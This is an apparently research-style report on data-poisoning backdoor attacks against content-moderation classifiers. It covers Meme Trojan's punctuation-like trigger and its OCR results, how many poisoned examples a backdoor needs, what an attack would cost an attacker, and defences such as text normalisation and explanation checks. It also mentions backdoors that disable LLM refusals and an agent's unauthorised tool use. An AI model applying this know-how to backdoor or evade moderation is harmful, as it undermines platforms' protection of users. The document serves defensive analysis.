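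Label-only poisoning doesn't change the posts, so the trigger has to be something that already occurs in them. Suppose a word appears only in posts that also contain the harmful word, and a dishonest labeller marks some of those posts "allowed". Training then adjusts the word's weight until the average predicted probability for these posts matches the share still labelled "forbidden". The labeller has to mislabel more than half of them if the threshold is 0.5, but only a little over a fifth if it is 0.8. The number needed might be a handful for an obscure phrase, but would be impossible for one labeller to reach if the word were common. Most research on label-only attacks is instead about lowering the model's overall accuracy.

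The obstacle largely disappears if the attacker wants other people's posts removed. The attacker can write abusive posts that contain the other side's slogan, and honest annotators will correctly label them "forbidden". The selection method also tends to pick these posts because they score high. In the toy classifier, each post raises the slogan's weight only slightly, in proportion to 0.12, because the model already scores the post as likely to be harmful. Genuine posts that contain the slogan lower its weight again, so the attack works best on phrases that seldom appear in the training data, like "all immigrants" in OpenAI's early model.

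### Operation Google

A 2016 campaign called "Operation Google" could have corrupted a classifier's training data, though its main purpose seems to have been evasion. *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (Magu, Joshi and Luo, 2017) describes how users replaced the names of ethnic and other groups in hateful posts with innocent words, including the names of technology companies, to avoid automatic detection by systems such as Google's Conversation AI. If a platform had labelled enough of those posts as hateful and trained on them, its classifier might have started to flag ordinary posts about the companies. The platform would then have had to choose between missing coded hateful posts and removing innocent ones.

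The campaign was probably too small for that. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, found that use of the code words there surged but had died down by 26 September, four days after the campaign's first hashtag appeared on Twitter. On the busiest day, the most popular hashtag appeared in only 5 of the 3 million tweets in the researchers' sample. At that rate, a random collection the size of Ali and colleagues' would be unlikely to contain even one. The count is too low because some posts would have used the code without a hashtag, but the study found that the campaign had much more impact on the board than on Twitter. It measured how often people used the words and didn't test whether any classifier changed as a result.

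### Does *Meme Trojan* change the labels?

Wang and colleagues want hateful memes with a trigger to be classified as "non-hateful", so they face the harder form of the label problem. Their threat model gives the attacker access to some of the training data but doesn't cover labels. In their training formula, the poisoned memes' labels are separate from those of the clean memes. A diagram in the conference version of their paper shows a hateful meme receiving the trigger and joining the poisoned set. Neither the formula nor the diagram explicitly shows that the meme's label changes.

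Wang and colleagues' results are hard to explain unless the attack changed some of the memes' labels. They picked 1% of the training memes at random, which comes to 85 in the Facebook dataset. About 38% of that dataset is hateful, so around 32 of the 85 would have been hateful. If all 85 had kept their original labels, the trigger would have appeared with "hateful" about as often as any random mark would, and the detectors would have had no basis for connecting it with "non-hateful". Yet in one set of tests on that dataset, four of the six detectors allowed every hateful meme that carried the trigger.

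So the experiments almost certainly use dirty labels, which means the attacker can change labels, an ability the threat model leaves out. Wang and colleagues don't report results for poisoned memes that keep their correct labels, so their success rates may not hold for an attacker who is an ordinary user.

### How many organisations are exposed?

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, conducted between April and July 2023. Outsiders had no access to the training data, according to 71.6% of respondents, while 6.6% said the data was publicly accessible. A backdoor attacker also needs to submit inputs to the finished model, and only 4.7% of respondents, or about 13 people, allowed outsiders access to both the training data and the model.

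Indirect access was more common. Among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, 17.4% got more than half of it from public sources, while 47.1% got none from them. An attacker could poison the public data at its source without access to the company's copy. Almost half of all respondents also fine-tuned models from third parties, so poisoned data in someone else's training set could affect their models too.

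Researchers have tended to assume much more control than this. Grosse and colleagues found that 20 of the 32 backdoor papers covered by *Wild Patterns Reloaded* assumed the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data. The other 12 assumed less than 10%. If a platform sampled its posts at random for training, an attacker would need to write at least a tenth of all posts to reach the 10–30% range. *Meme Trojan*'s 1% is much lower, but the number of examples a backdoor needs doesn't tell us whether an outsider could supply them.

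The survey doesn't establish how exposed moderation classifiers are. Its respondents worked in many industries, with healthcare and cybersecurity among the most common, and few of them may have run anything like a social platform. A platform trains on what the public writes, so an outsider can contribute an example without having access to the training data in the sense most respondents probably had in mind. But access may only mean permission to read the data, which isn't enough for poisoning. The researchers recruited people through personal contacts, social media and online communities, mostly in Europe and North America, and estimate a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is larger than the 4.7% itself.

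In an earlier survey by the same group, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) questioned 139 practitioners and found that some had encountered poisoning or evasion at work. Ordinary security problems, such as stolen computing resources and failures of access control, were more common and worried the practitioners more.

### When the model reads a written policy

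All of these routes depend on the platform training its classifier on labelled posts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the rules themselves and has to infer them from similarities among the examples. The models released with that announcement instead take a written policy along with each post and reason about whether the post breaks it. The platform can change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

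If a platform uses such a model without further training, its users' posts, reports and appeals cannot alter the weights. The attacker would have to poison the supplier's training data, which might include public web pages but is otherwise mostly inaccessible. These models are based on an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for agreeing with human experts about how to apply a policy, so an outsider would have little influence over those labels.

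Labelled posts are still useful, however. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the policy-reading models, which are also too slow and expensive to run on everything a large platform receives. OpenAI therefore uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content the policy-reading model should examine. If an attacker planted a backdoor in one of these classifiers, a harmful post with the trigger would never reach the policy-reading model.

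## How many poisoned examples does a backdoor need?

The work involved in a poisoning attack depends on how many examples the attacker has to get into the training set. Most papers instead report a poisoning rate, which is the percentage of the training set that is poisoned. A rate of 1% means 10 posts in a training set of 1,000, but 10,000 posts in a training set of a million. A platform can make the attack harder by collecting more data if the backdoor needs a certain rate, but if it needs a certain number of examples, more data doesn't help and may give the attacker more chances to slip them in.

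### From rates to counts

Wang and colleagues poisoned 1% of each of their three meme datasets. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked a toxic-comment classifier at several poisoning rates. They took a public collection of 159,571 labelled comments, kept all 16,225 toxic ones and an equal number of non-toxic ones, and set aside a tenth of these for validation, which left 29,205 for training.

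| Training set | Examples | Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook memes | 8,500 | 1% | 85 |
| MAMI (memes from Reddit) | 8,000 | 1% | 80 |
| HarMeme (memes from Twitter) | 3,013 | 1% | 30 |
| Toxic comments | 29,205 | 0.3% | 87 |
| Toxic comments | 29,205 | 1% | 292 |
| Toxic comments | 29,205 | 3% | 876 |

The attack on the Facebook memes and the smallest attack on the comments used almost the same number of poisoned examples, although one poisoning rate was more than three times the other. The rate also depends on choices unrelated to the attack, such as how much of a dataset researchers keep. Li, Liu and colleagues reached an attack success rate of nearly 98% with 87 poisoned comments, which would have made up about 0.05% of the collection if they had kept all of it.

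The counts for memes probably overstate how many examples were mainly responsible for the backdoor. As with the Facebook memes, only some of the randomly chosen ones would have been hateful, around 40 of the 80 in MAMI and 8 of the 30 in HarMeme. The rest were already labelled "non-hateful", so the detectors would have learned less about the trigger from them. Li, Liu and colleagues relabelled toxic comments as non-toxic, so each of their examples had a stronger effect.

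### Why a few examples can be enough

In the toy classifier, an example changes the rare token's weight only if it contains the token. Suppose the training procedure shifts a weight by 0.1 times the difference between the model's probability and the label. The first poisoned example lowers the token's weight by 0.088, and each later one lowers it by slightly less. If the other weights stay fixed, about 29 poisoned examples bring it to −2, which is low enough for a post with the token and one harmful word to get past a threshold of 0.5. This number is the same whether the training set has a thousand ordinary posts or a million, because none of them contains the token.

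The rare token always comes with the same label, so every example containing it pushes its weight in the same direction, whereas an ordinary word appears in both allowed and forbidden posts, which push its weight in opposite directions. Training also usually makes more than one pass through the data. Li, Liu and colleagues made three passes, so their 87 poisoned comments amounted to 261 training examples, counting repeats.

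Ordinary posts affect the backdoor because the genuine harmful posts among them keep the harmful word's weight up. Without those harmful posts, the toy classifier would start to allow harmful posts with or without the token.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that the contrast between examples with and without the trigger can make a backdoor stronger. They trained a small handwritten-digit classifier on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, plus 500 poisoned images of 0 to 4 that had a white patch and the label "7". When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5%. The classifier almost never labelled digits without the patch as 7.

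In one experiment with language models, researchers kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The backdoor worked best when 30% of the data was poisoned and didn't work at all when all of it was. It still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data they added. A moderation dataset normally has plenty of harmful posts without the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to add any to provide a contrast with the poisoned examples.

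### Does the number grow with the training set?

In a real network, unlike the toy classifier, training on ordinary examples could still gradually weaken or remove a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard amount, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

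The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and took a rise of more than 50 as a sign that the attack had worked. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, which is less than a twentieth of the share.

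Souly and colleagues tested fine-tuning too. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. They summarised the results with a fitted curve:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*)

Here *n* is the size of the training set and *k* is the number of poisoned examples. With 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of about 80% in a training set of 1,000 and 76% in a training set of 100,000. In the larger set, three or four more poisoned examples would raise the rate to about 80%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is a guide only within the range they tested.

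The required number changed much more with the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they cut the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The toy classifier also needs more steps to reach −2 when each step is smaller. A data poisoner can't choose the learning rate and probably doesn't know it.

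Later training could also weaken the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. For the GPT-3.5-Turbo backdoor, 100 later examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate to below 30%. Those examples directly opposed the switch to German, and a platform that doesn't know about a backdoor might not have examples so well suited to removing it.

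All of these backdoors had fairly simple effects, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. That may matter little for moderation, where the attacker only wants to change one answer. A bigger difference is that the researchers could write both the inputs and the responses, which is like controlling the labels. In the Llama experiments, the number of harmful requests without the trigger also always matched the number of poisoned ones, so only the harmless data grew independently of the poison. A growing moderation dataset would gain harmful posts too. The toy classifier results suggest that these extra posts wouldn't protect against a backdoor, but the Llama experiments don't test that.

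*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, April 2026), an Anthropic Fellows study, found a similar pattern for a safety classifier. A small, roughly constant number of poisoned examples was enough to install a backdoor at every training-set size tested.

### The constant can be 20 or 1,000

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs of a model that operates software tools. It counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run installed a backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the training set, and success became common at about 1,000. Grouping the runs by the share of poisoned examples showed no steady trend in success.

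This supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. The result also shows that the number required can vary widely between behaviours and models, so a platform couldn't safely assume that poisoning is harmless below 250 examples or any other published figure.

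The share of poisoned examples did affect how often backdoored models misbehaved on requests without the trigger. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on no more than 2% of these requests. Only 7 of the 27 whose training data was more than half poisoned did as well. An outsider is unlikely to supply most of a moderation dataset, so this limit would rarely hinder an attacker.

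*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports success with far fewer poisoned examples, and its reported rates imply a training set of roughly 550 examples. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 50% success with 19 poisoned examples and more than 90% with 23. A 7-billion-parameter model needed 15 or fewer to exceed 90%, so in this case the larger model was easier to poison.

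Because the threshold is so sharp, the attack could fail if a reviewer removes a few poisoned examples. Success also depends on chance. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' settings, four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. An attacker who gets only one attempt would therefore want to supply well over the minimum number of examples.

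### When the same number isn't enough

Earlier work on images shows that the number of poisoned examples is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 1% while they enlarged the dataset, so the number of poisoned images grew too. If success depended only on that number, it should have risen, but they found no consistent trend. The attacks they tested, which their inventors described as clean-label, rely on small, carefully calculated changes to each image, and some use no trigger.

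Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a backdoor attack that used 500 poisoned images. It succeeded 86% of the time when they recreated its original conditions, but 1% of the time in their own benchmark. The benchmark allowed smaller changes to the images, chose the classes at random and used different networks. Both tests used the same dataset and the same number and share of poisoned images, so neither the number nor the share can explain the drop.

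This is compatible with Souly and colleagues' result, because the number of examples needed can stay nearly constant as a dataset grows and still vary widely with the model, trigger or training settings. In *ToxScreen* (2026), backdoors that made language models misclassify their inputs succeeded at or near 100% of the time in some models, but only 2–15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. That same model was the most susceptible to backdoors that stopped it from refusing harmful requests, the type Souly and colleagues planted in its Instruct version. The small number of poisoned examples that worked in their Llama experiments may therefore not be enough to backdoor a classifier built on the same model.

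Clean labels make the attack harder for text too. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) used writing style as the trigger. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time at a poisoning rate of 1–2%. On hate speech, it never succeeded at a rate of 0.5% and succeeded only about 60% of the time at 10%. Accuracy on clean text stayed around 90% throughout, so ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the extra poison, though anyone reading the data would have had more chances to notice the pattern.

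Proofs don't give a universal number either. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows that a single poisoned example can be enough for certain simple models. The earlier proofs it reviews require anywhere from a constant number of examples to a fixed share of the training set.

### What 85 examples would cost

Suppose an attacker wants to get 85 poisoned posts into a platform's training data, the number used in the Facebook meme experiment. The platform picks one post in 1,000 at random for labelling, and its reviewers give one in ten of the attacker's selected posts the label the attacker wants. Both rates are hypothetical.

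posts needed = 85 ÷ (1/1,000 × 1/10) = 850,000

A thousand accounts would have to write 850 posts each to get 85 successes on average. For a 95% chance of at least 85, they would need about a million posts in total. If the backdoor needed 750 examples instead, they would have to write 7.5 million posts to get that many on average.

Even this is too favourable to the attacker, because 765 of the 850 posts that reach a reviewer contain the trigger but get the label "forbidden". If the platform trains on all 850, the trigger appears with "forbidden" nine times as often as with "allowed". The toy classifier would then give the token a slightly positive weight, making harmful posts that contain it a little more likely to get caught. The attacker would get 85 useful labels from 850,000 posts but no backdoor, unless the platform somehow left out most of the 765 posts labelled "forbidden".

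Harmless posts containing the trigger would avoid that problem, because reviewers would correctly allow nearly all of them. In the toy classifier, this clean-label poisoning takes about seven times as many examples, so the attacker would need 595 of them, or 595,000 posts at the same sampling rate. The results on hate speech suggest a real classifier could be harder to poison this way.

Labelling more posts could make the attack easier. If the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant and the platform labels two posts in 1,000 instead of one, the attacker needs only half as many posts. The platform would do better to spend the extra effort on checking labels or limiting how many training examples can come from one group of accounts.

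The same attack takes 85 rows through a public dataset that nobody checks, because no posts are lost and no labels contradict the attacker's. The survey of practitioners found that few outsiders can edit a company's own training data. But someone who publishes a dataset only has to wait for the company to download it.

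## Does the trigger work in a real moderation system?

Once a classifier has learned a trigger, the attacker still has to get the trigger to the classifier. Between the upload and the decision, a platform may shrink and compress the image, extract its text, clean up that text and run more than one check. Any of these steps could damage the trigger or keep it from affecting the decision. Most backdoor experiments feed the triggered input straight to the classifier. *Meme Trojan* includes one of the steps, text extraction, which makes a large difference to the results.

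### A trigger the detector can both see and read

A meme's meaning often depends on the picture and the caption together. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives the example of a compliment about how someone smells, which becomes an insult when the picture shows a skunk. Meme detectors therefore take two inputs, the image and the caption text. On a real platform, users upload only an image, so the system has to extract the text with optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds and reads writing in pictures.

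TrojVQA, an earlier attack on models that answer typed questions about images, activates its backdoor only when the image contains a patch and the question contains an extra word. An attacker who posts a meme has no text box in which to add that word. Wang and colleagues instead put a small mark that resembles punctuation into the image, close to the caption. The detector's image component receives the mark as pixels, and its text component also receives it if the OCR software reads it.

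The text matters more than the image. On the Facebook memes, Wang and colleagues found that a trigger only in the image succeeded 66–82% of the time, depending on the detector, while one only in the text succeeded 96–100% of the time. Their combined trigger did about as well as the text-only one. Keeping the mark out of the extracted text should therefore weaken the attack considerably.

About 32% of the memes in the three datasets contain punctuation that resembles the mark. A detector that confused the two would allow many hateful memes unrelated to the attack, and the platform might notice. The researchers changed the mark's fine detail to make it more distinctive. With this version, clean accuracy on the Facebook memes was 0.7 to 2.4 percentage points higher than with the plain mark. They don't report the accuracy of an unpoisoned detector, so it is unknown how much the backdoor reduces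 clean accuracy overall.

### Typed text and extracted text

Wang and colleagues attacked six detectors. Five of them (Late Fusion, MMBT, VisualBERT, ViLBERT and MMF Transformer) combine image and text processing in different ways, and the sixth, Mr.Harm, was trained partly on reasoning written by a large language model. The researchers trained each detector on each dataset with 1% of the memes poisoned. They then measured attack success with captions, including the trigger, typed in by hand and with captions extracted by an off-the-shelf OCR tool. The ranges cover the six detectors.

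| Dataset | Success with typed text | Success with OCR | Clean accuracy with OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.933–1.000 | 0.833–0.967 | 0.603–0.649 |
| MAMI | 0.901–0.970 | 0.475–0.554 | 0.688–0.719 |
| HarMeme | 0.828–0.994 | 0.563–0.667 | 0.802–0.867 |

The OCR column is the one that applies to a platform. Under the paper's threat model, attackers typically can't type text into the detector, and the typed results depend on their being able to.

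Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to OCR software that often fails to read punctuation, and to the complicated text in many MAMI memes. They sampled 100 memes from each dataset and found product logos in 29 from MAMI, 10 from HarMeme and 2 from Facebook. A logo can make the attack software misplace the mark. The drops were also larger in the datasets with more logos, but the mark was in the same place under both conditions, so logos probably explain only part of the difference.

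The researchers expect better OCR to make their attack more effective. A platform that upgraded its OCR to catch more hateful captions could unknowingly make this backdoor more reliable. If the platform removed punctuation from the extracted text before classifying it, it would also remove the text half of the trigger, however well the OCR worked.

### How many hateful memes pass without the trigger?

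An attack success rate includes hateful memes that the detector would have missed anyway. Wang and colleagues don't report that number, but it could be large, since clean accuracy on the Facebook memes was 0.60 to 0.66.

That test set has 1,000 memes, of which 490 are hateful, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025). A detector with an accuracy of 0.62 makes 380 mistakes, which are either hateful memes it allows or harmless memes it flags:

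490 × miss rate + 510 × false-alarm rate = 380

If the detector never flags a harmless meme, it misses 380 of the 490 hateful ones, or 78%. If half of its mistakes are false alarms, it misses 39% of them. An attack success rate of 0.85 could therefore mean that the trigger more than doubled the number of hateful memes that got through or hardly changed it.

The results for TrojVQA, which the researchers ran for comparison, help narrow this down. When the text comes from OCR, the TrojVQA trigger is missing its extra word, so the backdoor shouldn't activate, and its "success rate" should be close to the detector's ordinary miss rate. Subtracting TrojVQA's rate from the *Meme Trojan* rate for the same kind of detector gives a rough estimate of what the *Meme Trojan* trigger added.

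| Dataset | *Meme Trojan* with OCR | TrojVQA without its word | Difference for each detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.833–0.967 | 0.656–0.811 | 2 to 29 points |
| MAMI | 0.475–0.554 | 0.218–0.356 | 20 to 32 points |
| HarMeme | 0.563–0.667 | 0.500–0.586 | −2 to 17 points |

The attack had its highest success rates on the Facebook memes, but the trigger added less than 8 points there for three of the six detectors. On MAMI, where the attack seemed weakest, the trigger added at least 20 points for every detector.

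The estimate is imperfect because TrojVQA's patch was still in the image and may have had some effect alone, and because the two sets of detectors were trained on different poisoned memes. But on the Facebook memes, ordinary mistakes could account for all six TrojVQA rates, since none is higher than the miss rate that the detector's accuracy allows.

Part of the problem is that the Facebook dataset is deliberately difficult. Its creators added harmless memes that differ from hateful ones only in the picture or only in the words, so a detector has to use both. Guo, Zhang and Zeng (2026) report in *GatedCLIP* that their compact detector reached an AUROC of 0.66 on this dataset. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random hateful meme a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. A detector this weak misses so many hateful memes that an attacker would gain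 little from a backdoor.

### How many memes were in each test?

Wang and colleagues don't give the number of triggered memes they tested, but we can estimate it from the success rates. Nearly all the rates on the Facebook memes are multiples of 1/90. For example, 0.967 is 87 out of 90. The rates on MAMI are multiples of 1/101 and those on HarMeme are multiples of 1/174, so the tests probably used about 90, 101 and 174 memes.

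With 101 memes, a measured rate of 0.535 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.44 to 0.63. The six detectors' results on MAMI with OCR range from 48 to 56 memes, so the differences between them may be due to chance. The researchers describe their figures as averages of three runs, but the figures are multiples of 1/101, which such averages usually wouldn't be, so each may come from a single run.

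The attack's success rate on HarMeme may also be inflated by harmless memes. About 26% of that dataset is hateful, which would be roughly 93 of the 354 test memes, yet the attack seems to have been tested on 174. Some of those 174 may therefore have been harmless, and each one the detector correctly allowed would have counted as a success for the attack. If 81 were harmless and all of them passed, the success rate would be 0.47 even if the detector caught every hateful meme. The reported 0.563–0.667 would then mean that only 18–38% of the hateful memes got through.

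### The Neural Polarizer test

Wang and colleagues also tested their attack against the Neural Polarizer defence, which adds a trainable component to a backdoored model to filter out the trigger's influence. They added two of these components to VisualBERT, one for images and one for text. They don't say whether the captions were typed or extracted, so the table gives both earlier success rates.

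| Dataset | Success before (typed / OCR) | Success after | Clean accuracy before (typed / OCR) | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.000 / 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.656 / 0.649 | 0.509 |
| MAMI | 0.941 / 0.535 | 0.267 | 0.723 / 0.719 | 0.666 |
| HarMeme | 0.989 / 0.661 | 0.575 | 0.788 / 0.822 | 0.768 |

The Facebook result doesn't show whether the trigger still had any effect after the defence, because VisualBERT scored almost exactly what a detector that allowed every meme would score. Such a detector would be right about the 510 harmless memes, which gives an accuracy of 0.510 and an attack success rate of 1.000.

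With the other two triggers, TrojVQA and the plain mark, success on the Facebook memes fell to 0.167 and 0.244. The researchers conclude that their final trigger is harder to filter out because it blends with the meme's ordinary features. But accuracy with the other two was only 0.490 and 0.478, close to the 0.490 of a detector that flags everything. The defence seems to have ruined the detector all three times, leaving it biased towards "non-hateful" with the final trigger and "hateful" with the other two.

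*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out that an attack that severely reduces clean accuracy isn't useful, because the model's owner would notice. A defence that does the same isn't useful either, because a platform that saw accuracy fall from 0.65 to 0.51 would not deploy the repaired detector.

On the other two datasets, the detector kept most of its accuracy and the defence appears to have worked. The remaining success rates, 0.267 on MAMI and 0.575 on HarMeme, are within the range TrojVQA reached without its trigger word. Most of the memes that still got through may be ones the detector would have missed anyway.

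### Toxic comments in 2021

Text classifiers don't need OCR, but a platform may clean the text first. The toxic-comment attack by Li, Liu and colleagues targeted BERT, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but cleaning affects its two kinds of trigger very differently. Without poisoning, BERT reached an AUROC of 0.948 on the same task.

The first trigger replaces a few letters with characters from other alphabets that look the same. BERT divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces any word containing an unfamiliar character with an "unknown" token. This token acts as the trigger, like the rare token in the toy classifier. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the attack's success rate was 69–86% with the smallest replacement and 96–99% with the largest. In the attack with only 87 poisoned comments, the AUROC was 0.953, so the model worked as well as before on ordinary comments.

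The second trigger is a sentence that a language model writes to continue the comment. The wording is different each time, and BERT learns to recognise the generated style. A simple generator achieved about 99% success with 292 poisoned comments, while a more fluent one achieved 97% with 876. The fluent generator's test sentences covered different topics from those in the training data, which suggests that BERT wasn't relying on topic. When the trigger was instead a sentence drawn at random from about 9,600 real ones, success was only 38%, presumably because those sentences had no common style to learn.

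The results for generated sentences may be somewhat too high. Li, Liu and colleagues mostly describe adding the sentence to the end of a comment, but they once say that it replaces the comment's second half. If that half contained the abuse, the classifier's non-toxic label could have been correct. They also don't report how many toxic comments passed without a trigger, although the high AUROC suggests far fewer than in the meme experiments.

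Text normalisation, which converts unusual characters to standard ones, should stop the first trigger. The attackers chose their replacements from a public list of easily confused characters, and a platform can use the same list to restore the original word before the text reaches the classifier. If the platform also normalised its training data, the backdoor would never form. Li, Liu and colleagues accept that a word checker could filter out their look-alike characters, but warn that this takes time and could delete legitimate uses, such as mathematical formulas. Converting the characters instead of deleting them would avoid some of these losses.

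Normalisation does not change the generated sentences, because they contain only ordinary words. A platform could reword each post before classifying it, which might remove a trigger that is a particular word. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) proposes measuring an attack's success on paraphrased test texts, which would also show how well a trigger works after rewording. Rewording may be less effective against a trigger that is a writing style. A paraphrasing model's output is also generated text, so it could conceivably make both harmless and harmful posts resemble the trigger. Rewording every post would also be expensive and might remove the abuse the classifier is supposed to find.

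### Newer classifiers

Language models can now classify content themselves. *ToxScreen* includes backdoored models that label requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Unlike *Meme Trojan*, it also reports how often the same model makes the mistake without the trigger. The table shows the strongest backdoor for each model.

| Model | Harmful requests labelled "safe" without the trigger | With the trigger |
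|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1% | 100% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 14% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 15% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8% | 96% |

The trigger raised the error rate by at least 70 percentage points in five of the six models, so ordinary mistakes can't explain the result. However, most models in the benchmark had a poisoning rate of 10%, ten times the rate in *Meme Trojan*. Requests to a chatbot may also be easier to judge than memes.

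Even this comparison can mislead, so a careful test needs a third condition, in which the harmful post contains some other addition of about the same size. The researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens in place of the trigger, and 97% of them also made the Qwen3-4B classifier change its answer to "safe". The model had apparently learned to react to almost any extra word. Ordinary users would set off such a backdoor by accident, and the platform would have a good chance of noticing.

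According to *Learn Before You Judge* (2026), researchers now widely use multimodal large language models, which process images and text together, to detect hateful memes. Most of the detectors in *Meme Trojan* belong to an older generation. Many of the newer models can read the writing in a picture without separate OCR software, so the large drop between typed and extracted text might not occur with them. Wang and colleagues didn't attack any of these newer models, so their results don't show whether the trigger would work better or worse on them.

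### Compression, retraining and second opinions

Wang and colleagues didn't test what happens when a platform resizes or recompresses a meme. Detectors of this kind usually shrink images before processing them, so the mark probably survived some resizing in the experiments. Compression could do more harm, because formats such as JPEG discard fine detail, and the mark differs from ordinary punctuation in its fine detail.

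The effect also depends on where the poisoned examples came from. If the platform collected them from its own posts, it had already compressed them, so the classifier learned the trigger in its compressed form and new posts would match it. If the examples came from a public dataset, the classifier may have learned a sharper version of the trigger than the one in users' posts. The text half of the trigger is also more likely to work if the platform runs OCR on the original upload rather than on the compressed copy.

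Retraining doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. If the platform trains a new model from scratch on the same data, the poisoned examples plant the backdoor again. Further training on clean examples can weaken it, as Souly and colleagues found with language models. But *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that harmless later training can also make a hidden backdoor stronger. That study tested language models that used software tools and did no moderation, so its result may not apply to moderation classifiers. A platform could also strengthen the backdoor by using the classifier's own answers as training labels, because hateful posts with the trigger would return to the training set marked "allowed".

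A second classifier helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both were trained on the same poisoned dataset, both may have learned the trigger, and the second then adds very little. The second classifier also has to look for the kind of behaviour the attack produces. In the reinforcement-learning study, Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, checked 409 records from a poisoned training run and flagged 13. None of those 13 contained the malicious behaviour, which was an unauthorised use of a tool rather than the harmful content that Llama Guard looks for.

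The second check can compare the model's explanation with the post instead of using another classifier. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) planted backdoors in two language models with 7 billion parameters, which they used for several tasks, including toxicity detection. The triggers worked at least 98.7% of the time. They then asked each model to summarise the reason for its answer, and measured how closely the summary's wording matched the post. The system sent a post for review if the match was unusually poor compared with ordinary posts with the same label. On toxic comments, this reduced the attack's success to below 2% while flagging no more than 4% of ordinary comments. A filter that looks for out-of-place words left success at 80% or higher in the attacks with clearly reported results.

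This check only works with a model that can generate explanations for its decisions, and an attacker who expects it can prepare for it. In a separate test on news topics, Liu and Zou also trained the poisoned model to give plausible explanations. Even when the check was strict enough to flag 10% of ordinary articles, it missed 69–92% of the attacks. A more thorough check, which asked the model to quote its evidence and then tested the quotations, missed 46–63%.

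### What a person would notice

A human moderator can still recognize a hateful meme that contains a trigger, such as an odd mark near the caption, but the backdoor usually keeps the meme out of the review queue.

People who inspect training data have a different task, because they may need to notice the trigger itself. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025), people looked for signs of tampering in film reviews. They missed 22% of the poisoned reviews when the trigger was an inserted stock sentence, and 64% when it was a subtle feature of the writing style. Both attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time with 5% of the training data poisoned.

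An automatic quality score gave the opposite ranking, rating the stock sentence slightly better than the subtle style. This matters for *Meme Trojan*, which supports its claim that the trigger is hard to notice with automatic measures of image and text similarity and reports no test with human reviewers. A tiny change to an image will always score well on such measures, but a reviewer who saw the same mark in dozens of memes might become suspicious.

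### Putting the stages together

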